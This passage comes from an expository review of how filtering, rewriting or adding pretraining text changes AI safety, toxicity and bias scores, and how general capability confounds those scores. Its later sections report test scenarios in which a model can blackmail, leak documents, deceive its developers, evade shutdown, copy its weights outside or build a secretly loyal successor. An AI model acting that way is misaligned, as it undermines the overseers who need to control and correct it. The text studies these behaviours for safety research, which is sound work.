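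The official F1 score can also reward a model with no skill. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so F1 is 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Suppose a developer adds thousands of reports on industrial accidents to a corpus and the R-Judge F1 rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The model may have learned to spot danger, or it may just be answering "unsafe" more often.

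Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, none of the R-Judge, InjecAgent or AgentHarm scores had a clear association with success on those tasks, and the largest estimate was −0.23.

Only one association survived, between safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and safety on a separate set of harmful requests. The partial correlation was 0.72, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The two tests measure nearly the same thing, so this mainly shows that models that comply with harmful requests on one tend to comply on the other. Low capability can also raise the AgentHarm safety score, because an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the audit, had the best score.

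### Small panels and narrow ranges

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18, and the trade-off seen in the smaller set could easily have been chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that large about as often. The correlation among 18 models is also uncertain, because leaving out a single developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

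Small panels also miss real associations. With 18 models, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of about 0.62, and about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. So the lack of a clear link between the safety scores and task success is weak evidence that there is none.

A narrow range of models has a different effect, which is to lower a correlation even when capability matters as much as before. If the scatter around the line stays the same and the spread of capability shrinks to a fraction u of its old value, a correlation r becomes

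r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The ETHICS correlation of 0.82 would fall to about 0.58 among models with half the spread in capability, and to 0.34 among models with a quarter of the spread. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 as low. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a guide for rank correlations. Versions of one model trained on slightly different corpora would differ even less in capability. A developer who compared ten such versions might find no correlation between ETHICS and MMLU and conclude that ETHICS doesn't depend on capability, even though capability had the same weight in the ETHICS score as before.

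### Developers and release dates

Two scores can also rise together because they have a common cause. A developer chooses the training data, the post-training and the rules on what a model should refuse, and all of these affect both capability and conduct. The audit had enough models to compare correlations among models from the same developer for two of its safety tests. In one, the model plays an agent in a fictional company and can resort to blackmail or leak documents. The other is the set of harmful requests.

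| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | Capability and declining harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

No single row is reliable, since four models would fall in exactly reverse order by chance one time in 24. But if capability had the same effect on conduct everywhere, the signs of the correlations would probably agree more often. The correlations average near zero, at −0.14 and 0.26. A developer whose own stronger models behave worse would learn little from a pooled figure.

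Models with similar capability also behaved very differently. Among three with similar MMLU and GPQA results, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. When capability was adjusted for, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation on this test and more than half on the harmful requests. This is some of the best evidence that conduct depends on a developer's choices as well as capability, but it doesn't show which choices matter. The differences could come from training text, post-training or abilities that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

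The correlation in the blackmail test also varied with which models were sampled. Capability had a correlation of −0.44 with safe conduct among the original 21 models, 0.07 among the 19 that Wang and colleagues added, and −0.16 among all 40. They had predicted a weaker correlation for the larger set, but the interval for the change runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so they can't tell whether newer models follow a different pattern.

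Release date is another common cause. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) measured its effect on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. Zhu ran a factor analysis on 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve tests. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but uses only the variation the tests share. Zhu then applied date adjustment, which means predicting each test's scores from the release date, subtracting the prediction, and repeating the factor analysis on what is left.

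Before the adjustment, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared, and release date explained half of the differences between models on that factor. After the adjustment, the first factor's share was 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just below the threshold of 15 that Zhu had set in advance, and its interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the true drop could be zero. With only one configuration per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. The design follows a thesis by Ryan Kearns, who removed the effect of model scale on an older leaderboard and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

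None of the twelve tests concerns ethics or bias. But in the "contingent" world Epoch AI described, ETHICS and MMLU scores would also rise together from year to year without one ability driving both. Comparing only models from the same few months avoids this problem but leaves fewer models with a narrower range.

### What one capability number misses

All of these adjustments rely on a measure of capability, and an imperfect measure removes only part of capability's effect. Wang and colleagues first used the MMLU scores that developers publish, then replaced them with their own results from asking every model identical questions. In a principal component analysis, MMLU's loading, or how closely it follows the main component, rose from 0.42 to 0.74. The published scores apparently contained a good deal of noise because developers had used different test procedures.

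Wang and colleagues warn that such error can create a partial correlation as well as weaken one. For example, two safety scores that each correlate at 0.80 with true capability, and otherwise have nothing in common, correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Perfect adjustment for capability would reduce this to zero. But if the capability measure correlates at only 0.90 with true capability, each safety score correlates with the measure at 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.25. Adding more models wouldn't remove this spurious correlation. With 200 models it would be highly significant, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a shared disposition.

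Besides containing random error, a measure of capability can leave out some abilities. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, so an adjustment based on them leaves skill with tools or long documents in the residuals. Zhu's results suggest that such extra abilities exist but improve prediction only modestly. A single average of the other tests predicted 77% of the variation in a held-out test of paid work or tool use, and three factors predicted 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees.

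Disposition isn't one number either. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to the 5,255 items of eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty d and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. The probability that a model gives the safe answer is then

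P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − d)]).

The researchers estimated one ability per benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is the least certain, because two factors are enough by some of their statistical criteria, and they say they can't clearly decide between two and three. A single factor is too few by all the criteria.

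Stricter refusal raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where the safe answer is a refusal, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A corpus that made a model stricter would raise the first two scores and lower the third, so its effect on an average of such tests would depend mainly on how many of each kind were included.

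Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't measure capability separately, so their factors aren't necessarily dispositions. Refusal strictness looks like one, since it describes a choice between two responses that almost any model can give. Truthfulness could be largely general knowledge. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), as one would expect if truthfulness reflects knowledge and refusal strictness reflects a policy on refusals.

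### When capability is part of the trait

Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. For example, a story might describe a man who reads out his friend's wedding speech as a joke, not realising that her late father wrote it. To judge whether he did wrong, a model must keep track of what he knew and what she felt. That skill also helps with everyday reasoning tests, so it raises the capabilities score. If a corpus improved exactly this skill, the model would get better at moral judgement, but the adjustment would subtract that improvement. Zhu makes a similar point about adjusting for date, which removes real progress along with the passage of time.

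How much to adjust therefore depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a corpus taught a model to recognise wrongdoing, better comprehension is part of the result, so the adjusted figure is too strict. If the claim is that the model has become less willing to do wrong when it can, better comprehension could explain the result instead, so the developer has to remove its effect. This is why the adjustment suits ambiguous BBQ and the blackmail test better than ETHICS.

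Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. The Defining Issues Test, which grew out of Kohlberg's work, presents moral dilemmas and scores people on which considerations they find most important. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, studied adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. They scored higher than classmates of average ability and college freshmen four to five years older. That fits the suspicion that the test largely measures verbal ability, though clever teenagers may also reason better about moral questions. Stephen Thoma and colleagues argued in 1999 that the test doesn't reduce to verbal ability. A useful comparison would take people of equal verbal ability and check whether those with higher scores also act differently. But if verbal ability helps people reason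 about moral questions, holding it equal hides part of what the test was built to detect.

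## Experiments that remove or rewrite training text

A more direct way to study curation is to train the same model on two versions of a corpus, then compare the two resulting models' behavior and general ability. Researchers have done this with filters since 2021, usually to reduce toxicity. Most measure toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. Some studies use this classifier both to filter the training text and to grade the model, so its mistakes can distort both steps.

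### Toxicity filters and minority groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained one model on the whole corpus and the others only on documents with toxicity scores up to 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Each model generated 25 continuations for each of thousands of short openings. With harmless openings, the chance that at least one continuation scored as toxic fell from 44% for the unfiltered model to 17% under the strictest filter. With toxic openings, it fell from 87% to 41%.

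The strictest filter also made the model worse at language. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss on ordinary text rose to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. The filtered model may have written less toxic text simply because it was a weaker model. Comparing its toxicity with that of the smaller unfiltered model is one way to check.

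| Model | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, all of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, all of C4 | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The filter raised the loss by 0.17 on clean text and by 0.90 on toxic text. Shrinking the model raised both losses by similar amounts, 0.25 and 0.29. So the filter made the model worse at predicting text in general, but affected toxic language much more. Toxicity rates for the small model would complete the comparison.

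Filtering also raised the model's loss unevenly across social groups. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The toxicity classifier probably caused much of this unevenness. Of the strictly filtered model's texts that still scored as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay", and human raters found most of the high-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models harmless.

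Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same side effect in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. They trained the finished model further on comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic, without changing its pretraining corpus. They then tested it on tweets in African-American English, each paired with a version in white-aligned English, so a difference in topic couldn't explain the result. The further training raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on both versions, but more on the African-American one. Their most dramatic figure, a perplexity nearly 400 times as high in one dialect as in the other, comes from a method that steers a finished model's output, so it doesn't show the effect of filtering.

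Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and words for minority groups often appear in text labeled "toxic" because many abusive comments target those groups. A filter trained on these labels removes harmless text by and about the same people. A developer who looked only at toxicity scores would see a clear improvement, even though the model had become less useful to some of the people the filter was meant to protect.

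### Quality filters and the route through competence

Quality filters aren't meant to change a model's social dispositions. Typically, a classifier scores how closely a web page resembles sources such as Wikipedia and books, and the developer drops the pages that score badly. If the model's score on an ethics or bias benchmark then improves, an obvious explanation is that the model reads better. Quality filtering is therefore the clearest case of curation that can raise these scores by making a model more capable.

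Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, partly to compare quality and toxicity filters. The table shows results for four of the filters they applied to C4, as percentage changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Text removed | Text kept | Answering questions | Identifying toxic text | Writing toxic text |
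|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 73% | +1.2 | +1.2 | +11.1 |
| High quality | 73% | −3.1 | −0.9 | +9.7 |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

In all four rows, toxicity identification and general question answering move in the same direction. A developer who had only removed badly written pages could report the first row's 1.2% gain as greater sensitivity to abuse. Test format is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on both tasks before testing it. In the last two rows, exposure to insults could also affect the result, because a model that has read more of them should be better at spotting them.

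Models wrote more toxic text both when the researchers removed the worst pages and when they removed the best ones, so toxic writing doesn't follow competence in this way. The mix of text that remains may matter more. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores on average than less toxic ones. Books, for example, are well edited but contain a lot of profanity and sex. A quality filter can therefore leave a corpus with a larger share of toxic text, although this wouldn't explain why removing the best pages also increased toxic writing.

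The 11.1% increase also depends on the choice of baseline. Longpre and colleagues give two sets of results for training on unfiltered C4, and the increase is only about 6% against the other set. The toxicity filter's effect is much more certain, with a reduction of about a third against either baseline.

The toxicity filter probably hurt question answering more because of what it removed than because of how much it removed. Having less text to learn from could lower general scores by itself, but the filters in the first and third rows kept similar amounts, and question answering improved with one and got worse with the other. Even the strictest quality filter, which kept only 46% of the text, left question answering slightly better than before.

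The researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 collections. Removing books, which were 7% of the text, reduced the model's toxic writing by 6.2% but made it 1.3% worse at identifying toxic text and 2.7% worse at answering questions. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the text, increased toxic writing by 4.2%.

### Toxic text and later correction

Post-training can change which corpus looks better. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as 5% to 25% of the text. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

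One of these was steering. The researchers train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to find a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. While the model writes, they push its activations away from the toxic end. This works best when the direction for toxicity overlaps little with the directions for other concepts, since otherwise the push disturbs those too. If vᵢ is the unit vector for concept i, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

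Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

An entanglement of 0 means a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with twelve features and only four dimensions to store them in, some overlap was unavoidable, but a rare feature's entanglement fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected the same of toxicity, so a model trained on very little toxic text would have no toxicity direction distinct enough to steer along.

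The table compares training on no 4chan text with training on 10% 4chan text, the share that gave the best results. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the prompts come from the ToxiGen dataset. Direct preference optimisation is a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse replies.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
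|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The forum posts made the base model more toxic but easier to correct. With weak steering, its toxicity was less than half that of the clean model. The two models had almost the same loss, so a difference in general capability is unlikely to explain the gap. A developer who tested only the base models would have wrongly chosen the clean corpus.

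The advantage is smaller on a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts. Medium steering brought the 4chan model to a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the clean model to 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, so the results were about equal. Strong steering also cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, but with 200 prompts that difference could be due to chance. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, so a model trained on an equal amount of extra clean text would have been a useful control.

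Li and colleagues report that moderate amounts of 4chan text in the training data also raised scores on MMLU, the broad exam, and suggest that the forum adds linguistic variety. I would be cautious about that result because models with one billion parameters and so little training text probably score close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, rewrite the mildly and moderately harmful ones. One page displaying a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why. They turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned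 those dialogues into short moral lessons.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text. Every model then received the same safety training, followed by ordinary training on school mathematics, which often weakens a model's refusals. The middle column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) | Average of nine capability tests (%) |
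|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Safe and rewritten documents | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 | – |
| The same, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 |

Filtering alone made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also write that the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their own figures, adding the lessons cut compliance by 5.1 points, while adding the refusals cut it by 8.5. They added each ingredient on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have given different gains.

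The capability average is less informative than it looks, because the models were close to guessing on two of the nine tests (MMLU and CommonsenseQA) and solved under 8% of the mathematics problems. Without those three tests, the average is still about the same for unfiltered text (55.3%) and the full mixture (55.4%). Compliance nearly halved while general ability barely changed, which is good evidence of a targeted effect. It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond the compliance test, because the refusal dialogues closely resemble it.

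The researchers also labelled harmful pretraining documents by inserting a warning tag at random points in the text. When the model wrote a reply, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tag appeared only in fine-tuning. Part of this gain comes from the search, so the result doesn't show what the model would write without it.

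### Removing one area of knowledge

The best evidence that a filter can be precise comes from an attempt to filter out knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. A weaker version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a second classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

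The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the models trained on the filtered text did no better than chance on it. These models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and the non-biological parts of MMLU. They still lacked the filtered knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, while post-training safeguards failed much sooner under such training.

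In a follow-up experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then added these to the training text, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False biology can't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Scores can evidently rise because a model is familiar with a kind of text, even when that text is wrong.

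### Why a disposition is harder to filter out

Specialist facts appear in a small share of documents, which have a recognisable vocabulary, but flattery appears in letters, reviews, novels and sales copy, often in words that people also use sincerely. A filter broad enough to catch most flattery would also remove a lot of ordinary text.

Removing examples of bad conduct also works differently from removing knowledge. A model that has never read how to culture a particular virus can't explain how to do it, but a model that has never read a flattering reply still has to answer the user who asks whether his poem is brilliant, and the filter doesn't determine what it will say. Compliance increased after Maini and colleagues removed all the harmful text, which is an example of this problem. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which mainly adds text, likewise reports that its approach doesn't obviously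 require filtering the rest of the corpus.

A prompt can also supply what the filter removed from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. Welbl and colleagues' strictly filtered model was far more likely to write something toxic after a toxic opening than after a harmless one. This matters a great deal when the filter targets a disposition such as flattery, because a user who clearly wants praise provides the cue in every conversation.

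Finally, the tendency to flatter may not come from the filtered text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never changed their answers to follow cues such as a user's stated opinion. Their activations contained traces of the tendency, which post-training amplified three- to fivefold. The 2024 finding that more capable base models flatter more is compatible with this, because it is based on ranks and the differences between models may have been small. If post-training is the main source of the tendency, removing flattery from a pretraining corpus would do little to reduce it.

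### Swapping demographic terms

Changes aimed at stereotypes can be much lighter. In demographic swapping, the developer keeps each document but changes the words that identify a group, so that "the nurse finished her shift" becomes "the nurse finished his shift". If a share p of the sentences about nurses use "she" and the developer swaps a random share s of all of them, the new share is

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p).

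When s is one half, p′ is one half regardless of the original share. Rewriting has an advantage over filtering because it barely changes grammar, topic or length, so a shift in a bias score is unlikely to come from better prose.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a model to make such swaps, using human-written examples. Language models pretrained on the swapped text were typically fairer and did no worse on the tasks they tested. But some swaps turn true sentences about history or medicine into false ones. Swapping also evens out the same difference that CrowS-Pairs measures, so a better score there may not carry over to long conversations or stories.

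Swapping assumes that imbalances in the text cause the bias. *How far can bias go?* (2024) supports this by comparing a full pretraining corpus with the behaviour of models trained on it. Imbalances in how the corpus represented groups strongly influenced the models, which amplified them. The study compared existing text and models, so it can't show how models trained on a corrected corpus would behave.

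A model can also amplify a bias in its training text without learning a stronger association than the text contains. If 80% of the sentences about nurses use "she", a model that has learned this share exactly and always writes the most probable word will write "she" every time. A model that has learned the share less accurately may switch between "she" and "he". Better learning could therefore make a model look more biased, much as better reading did on the ambiguous half of BBQ.

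### Social scores and capability side by side

In the last column, "together" means the social score and general capability both improved or both got worse. "Apart" means they moved in opposite directions or only the social score clearly changed.

| Study and change | Social score | General capability | How they moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues: toxicity filter | Less toxic text, worse coverage of minority groups | Worse | Apart for toxicity, together for coverage |
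| Xu and colleagues: further training on non-toxic comments | Less toxic text, worse handling of African-American English | Slightly worse on other non-toxic text | Apart for toxicity, together for dialect |
| Longpre and colleagues: toxicity filter | Less toxic text, worse at identifying it | Worse | Apart for writing, together for identifying |
| Longpre and colleagues: quality filter | More toxic text, better at identifying it | Better | Apart for writing, together for identifying |
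| Li and colleagues: 10% forum posts | More toxic at first, less toxic after correction | About the same before correction and with weak steering | Apart |
| Maini and colleagues: rewriting, refusals and moral lessons | Fewer harmful requests fulfilled | About the same | Apart |
| O'Brien and colleagues: filter for hazardous biology | None; the target was knowledge, which fell | No observed loss | Not both measured |
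| Qian and colleagues: demographic swapping | Typically fairer | No reported loss | Apart |
| *How far can bias go?*: no change to the corpus | Bias follows imbalances in the text | No comparison of corpora | Not both measured |

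## Experiments that add text showing chosen values or conduct

Filtering removes examples of bad conduct but doesn't show the model what to do instead, which added text can do. *Alignment Pretraining* tested both approaches on text about AI. Pretraining text includes a great many stories, news reports and essays about what AI systems do, many of them unflattering. When someone later addresses the model as an AI assistant, it may behave as the AIs in that text did. The study calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned action here is one that works against what the developers intend, such as deceiving them or evading shutdown.

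### Four corpora with different text about AI

The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one on the unfiltered text and another on a version without documents about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, amounting to about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AIs behave badly ("negative" text), and the other got documents in which AIs behave well ("positive" text).

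The word-list filter removed any document that mentioned "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "LLM" even once, or that contained both a general term such as "robot" and a word such as "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining text. It also removed neutral news and ordinary technical writing, so the filtered model was trained without most text about AI, whether positive or negative.

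Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on writing about AI safety, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers generated training documents for 2,671 of the questions. On average, each of these questions has about 2,800 documents that show an AI in a similar situation choosing well, and about as many that show one choosing badly. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether the training also affects choices in situations the documents weren't written for.

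The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The columns marked "after" are for assistants that had all received the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last column gives each assistant's average score on seven capability tests, including MMLU, school mathematics and science questions.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched, after | Held-out, after | Capability, after |
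|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 | 49 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 | 48 |
| Unfiltered plus negative text | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 46 |
| Unfiltered plus positive text | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 45 |

Adding positive documents reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and most of the reduction remained after post-training. Combining them with filtering helped only a little more than adding them alone. A model trained on the filtered text plus positive documents chose the misaligned action on 4.2% of the matched questions before post-training and 7.3% after.

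Adding negative text barely changed the base model, but after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. On the matched questions after post-training, the model trained with positive text beat the unfiltered model by 24.2 points, and the one trained with negative text beat it by 12.6. The study suggests that training on examples of bad conduct may make a model easier to correct, as happened with the models trained on 4chan posts. If so, part of the benefit comes from training on such dilemmas, whatever the AI in them does.

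### Adding the text late

The researchers also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only during an extra billion tokens of training after it. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions.

| When the model read the documents | Positive, before post-training | Negative, before | Positive, after | Negative, after |
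|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 50.8 | 9.3 | 20.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 67.2 | 13.8 | 42.3 |
| After midtraining | 0.9 | 73.5 | 9.4 | 42.6 |

Adding the text late in training changed the base models more than spreading it throughout training. The puzzling result with negative text also disappeared, since models trained on it late were still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. Adding text late lets developers try a new set of documents without repeating pretraining.

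The last row is also the strongest evidence in the study that the documents' content matters. Both models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same amount of synthetic text, produced in much the same way, about similar dilemmas. One chose the misaligned action in 1% of the questions and the other in 74%. After post-training, their average capability scores were 47% and 49%. A general gain in reading or reasoning can't explain why their choices moved in opposite directions.

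### Competence as an explanation

The model's average on the capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the positive documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared late. The general capability term in the earlier formula for a change in a score would therefore be zero or negative, so the improvement must come from another term.

On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, the unfiltered model got 66% right and the model with positive text throughout got 55%, hardly better than guessing. Yet that second model picked the misaligned action in only 9% of two-way dilemmas, so it hasn't simply become better at two-way questions.

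The fall in capability may not be real, though. Scores on single tests varied widely between models, with mathematics results ranging from 24% to 38% among those trained on synthetic text. Adding positive documents to the filtered corpus lowered the average by at most one point. A cautious reading is that capability didn't improve, which is enough to count against a pure competence explanation.

Practice with the test format could also raise a model's score. To guard against this, the researchers included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in every model's midtraining, citing Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. The synthetic documents were articles, lectures, stories and similar texts, so they shouldn't have given one model much more practice with lettered options than another.

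These checks don't rule out a narrower kind of learning. MMLU and PIQA don't test whether a model understands what it means to copy its own weights to an outside server, or why developers would object. A model trained on thousands of documents about such cases would learn this, and could then recognise the approved answer more often. It would have gained moral knowledge, whether or not its disposition had changed.

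### Misaligned choices and random answers

With two options, a model that answers at random makes the misaligned choice half the time. The unfiltered model's 44.7% is close to that, so it may not show any disposition. If a model guesses on a share g of the questions and picks the misaligned action with probability m on the rest, its rate is

R = g/2 + (1 − g)m.

A rate of 44.7% is equally consistent with a model that understands every question and picks the misaligned action in 44.7% of them (g = 0) and with one that guesses on 89% of the questions and never knowingly picks that action (m = 0). The model with positive text throughout guesses on at most 18% of the questions. If guessing alone explained both rates, the positive text would have raised the share of questions the model understood from about a ninth to about four fifths.

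The late additions make that hard to believe. The extra billion tokens were less than 0.2% of what the model had already been trained on, but they brought the rate down to 0.9%. So little text is unlikely to have taught the model to follow the scenarios, so it could probably already tell most of the options apart, unless the documents taught it some simple cue for picking the right one. Guessing also can't explain the model that ended at 73.5%, because guessing would keep the rate near 50%.

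Llama 2 7B, an older model with similar capability scores, gives some indirect support. Without a prompt about its role, it chose the misaligned action in 44.1% of the matched questions, which again looks like guessing. When the prompt told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate fell to 18.8%. It can't have guessed on more than 38% of the questions then, so unless the prompt also made it read more carefully, many of its earlier misaligned choices weren't guesses. The same wording had a weaker effect on the unfiltered model after post-training, whose rate was 33.5% with it and 41.0% with a prompt that only called it an AI assistant.

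Choosing option A or B regardless of content has the same effect as guessing. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so this position bias favours neither action, but answers chosen this way are still misaligned 50% of the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. If it chose by position in 20% of the questions, for example, and otherwise behaved exactly like the filtered model, its rate of misaligned answers would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30.9% = 34.7%. Position bias could therefore account for nearly 4 of the 14 points between the two models, the gap on which the study bases its claim that ordinary writing about AI makes models misaligned.

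To check the questions, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. GPT-5.2 could clearly identify the misaligned action in both cases, so its answers depended only on the role it was given. Running the same two prompts on the small models would show how many of the questions they can identify it in.

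A model with no preference would score 50%, so a model that scores 45% doesn't lean strongly towards deception or power, whatever the mix of guessing and choice. The positive text is better described as giving a strong preference to a model that had little consistent preference.

### How close the documents were to the test

The researchers had the test questions in front of them when they wrote the documents, which a developer would normally regard as teaching to the test. Misaligned choices also fell on the held-out questions, from 40% to 6%, which partly addresses this objection. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on overlapping topics. In the paper's printed examples, the aligned action often ends with a downside, introduced by "even though" or "even if", whereas the misaligned action often ends with an excuse, introduced by "since". A model could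 learn to prefer answers that accept a downside without learning much about AI conduct. That would still change which answers it picks, but the change might not carry over to a task without such wording.

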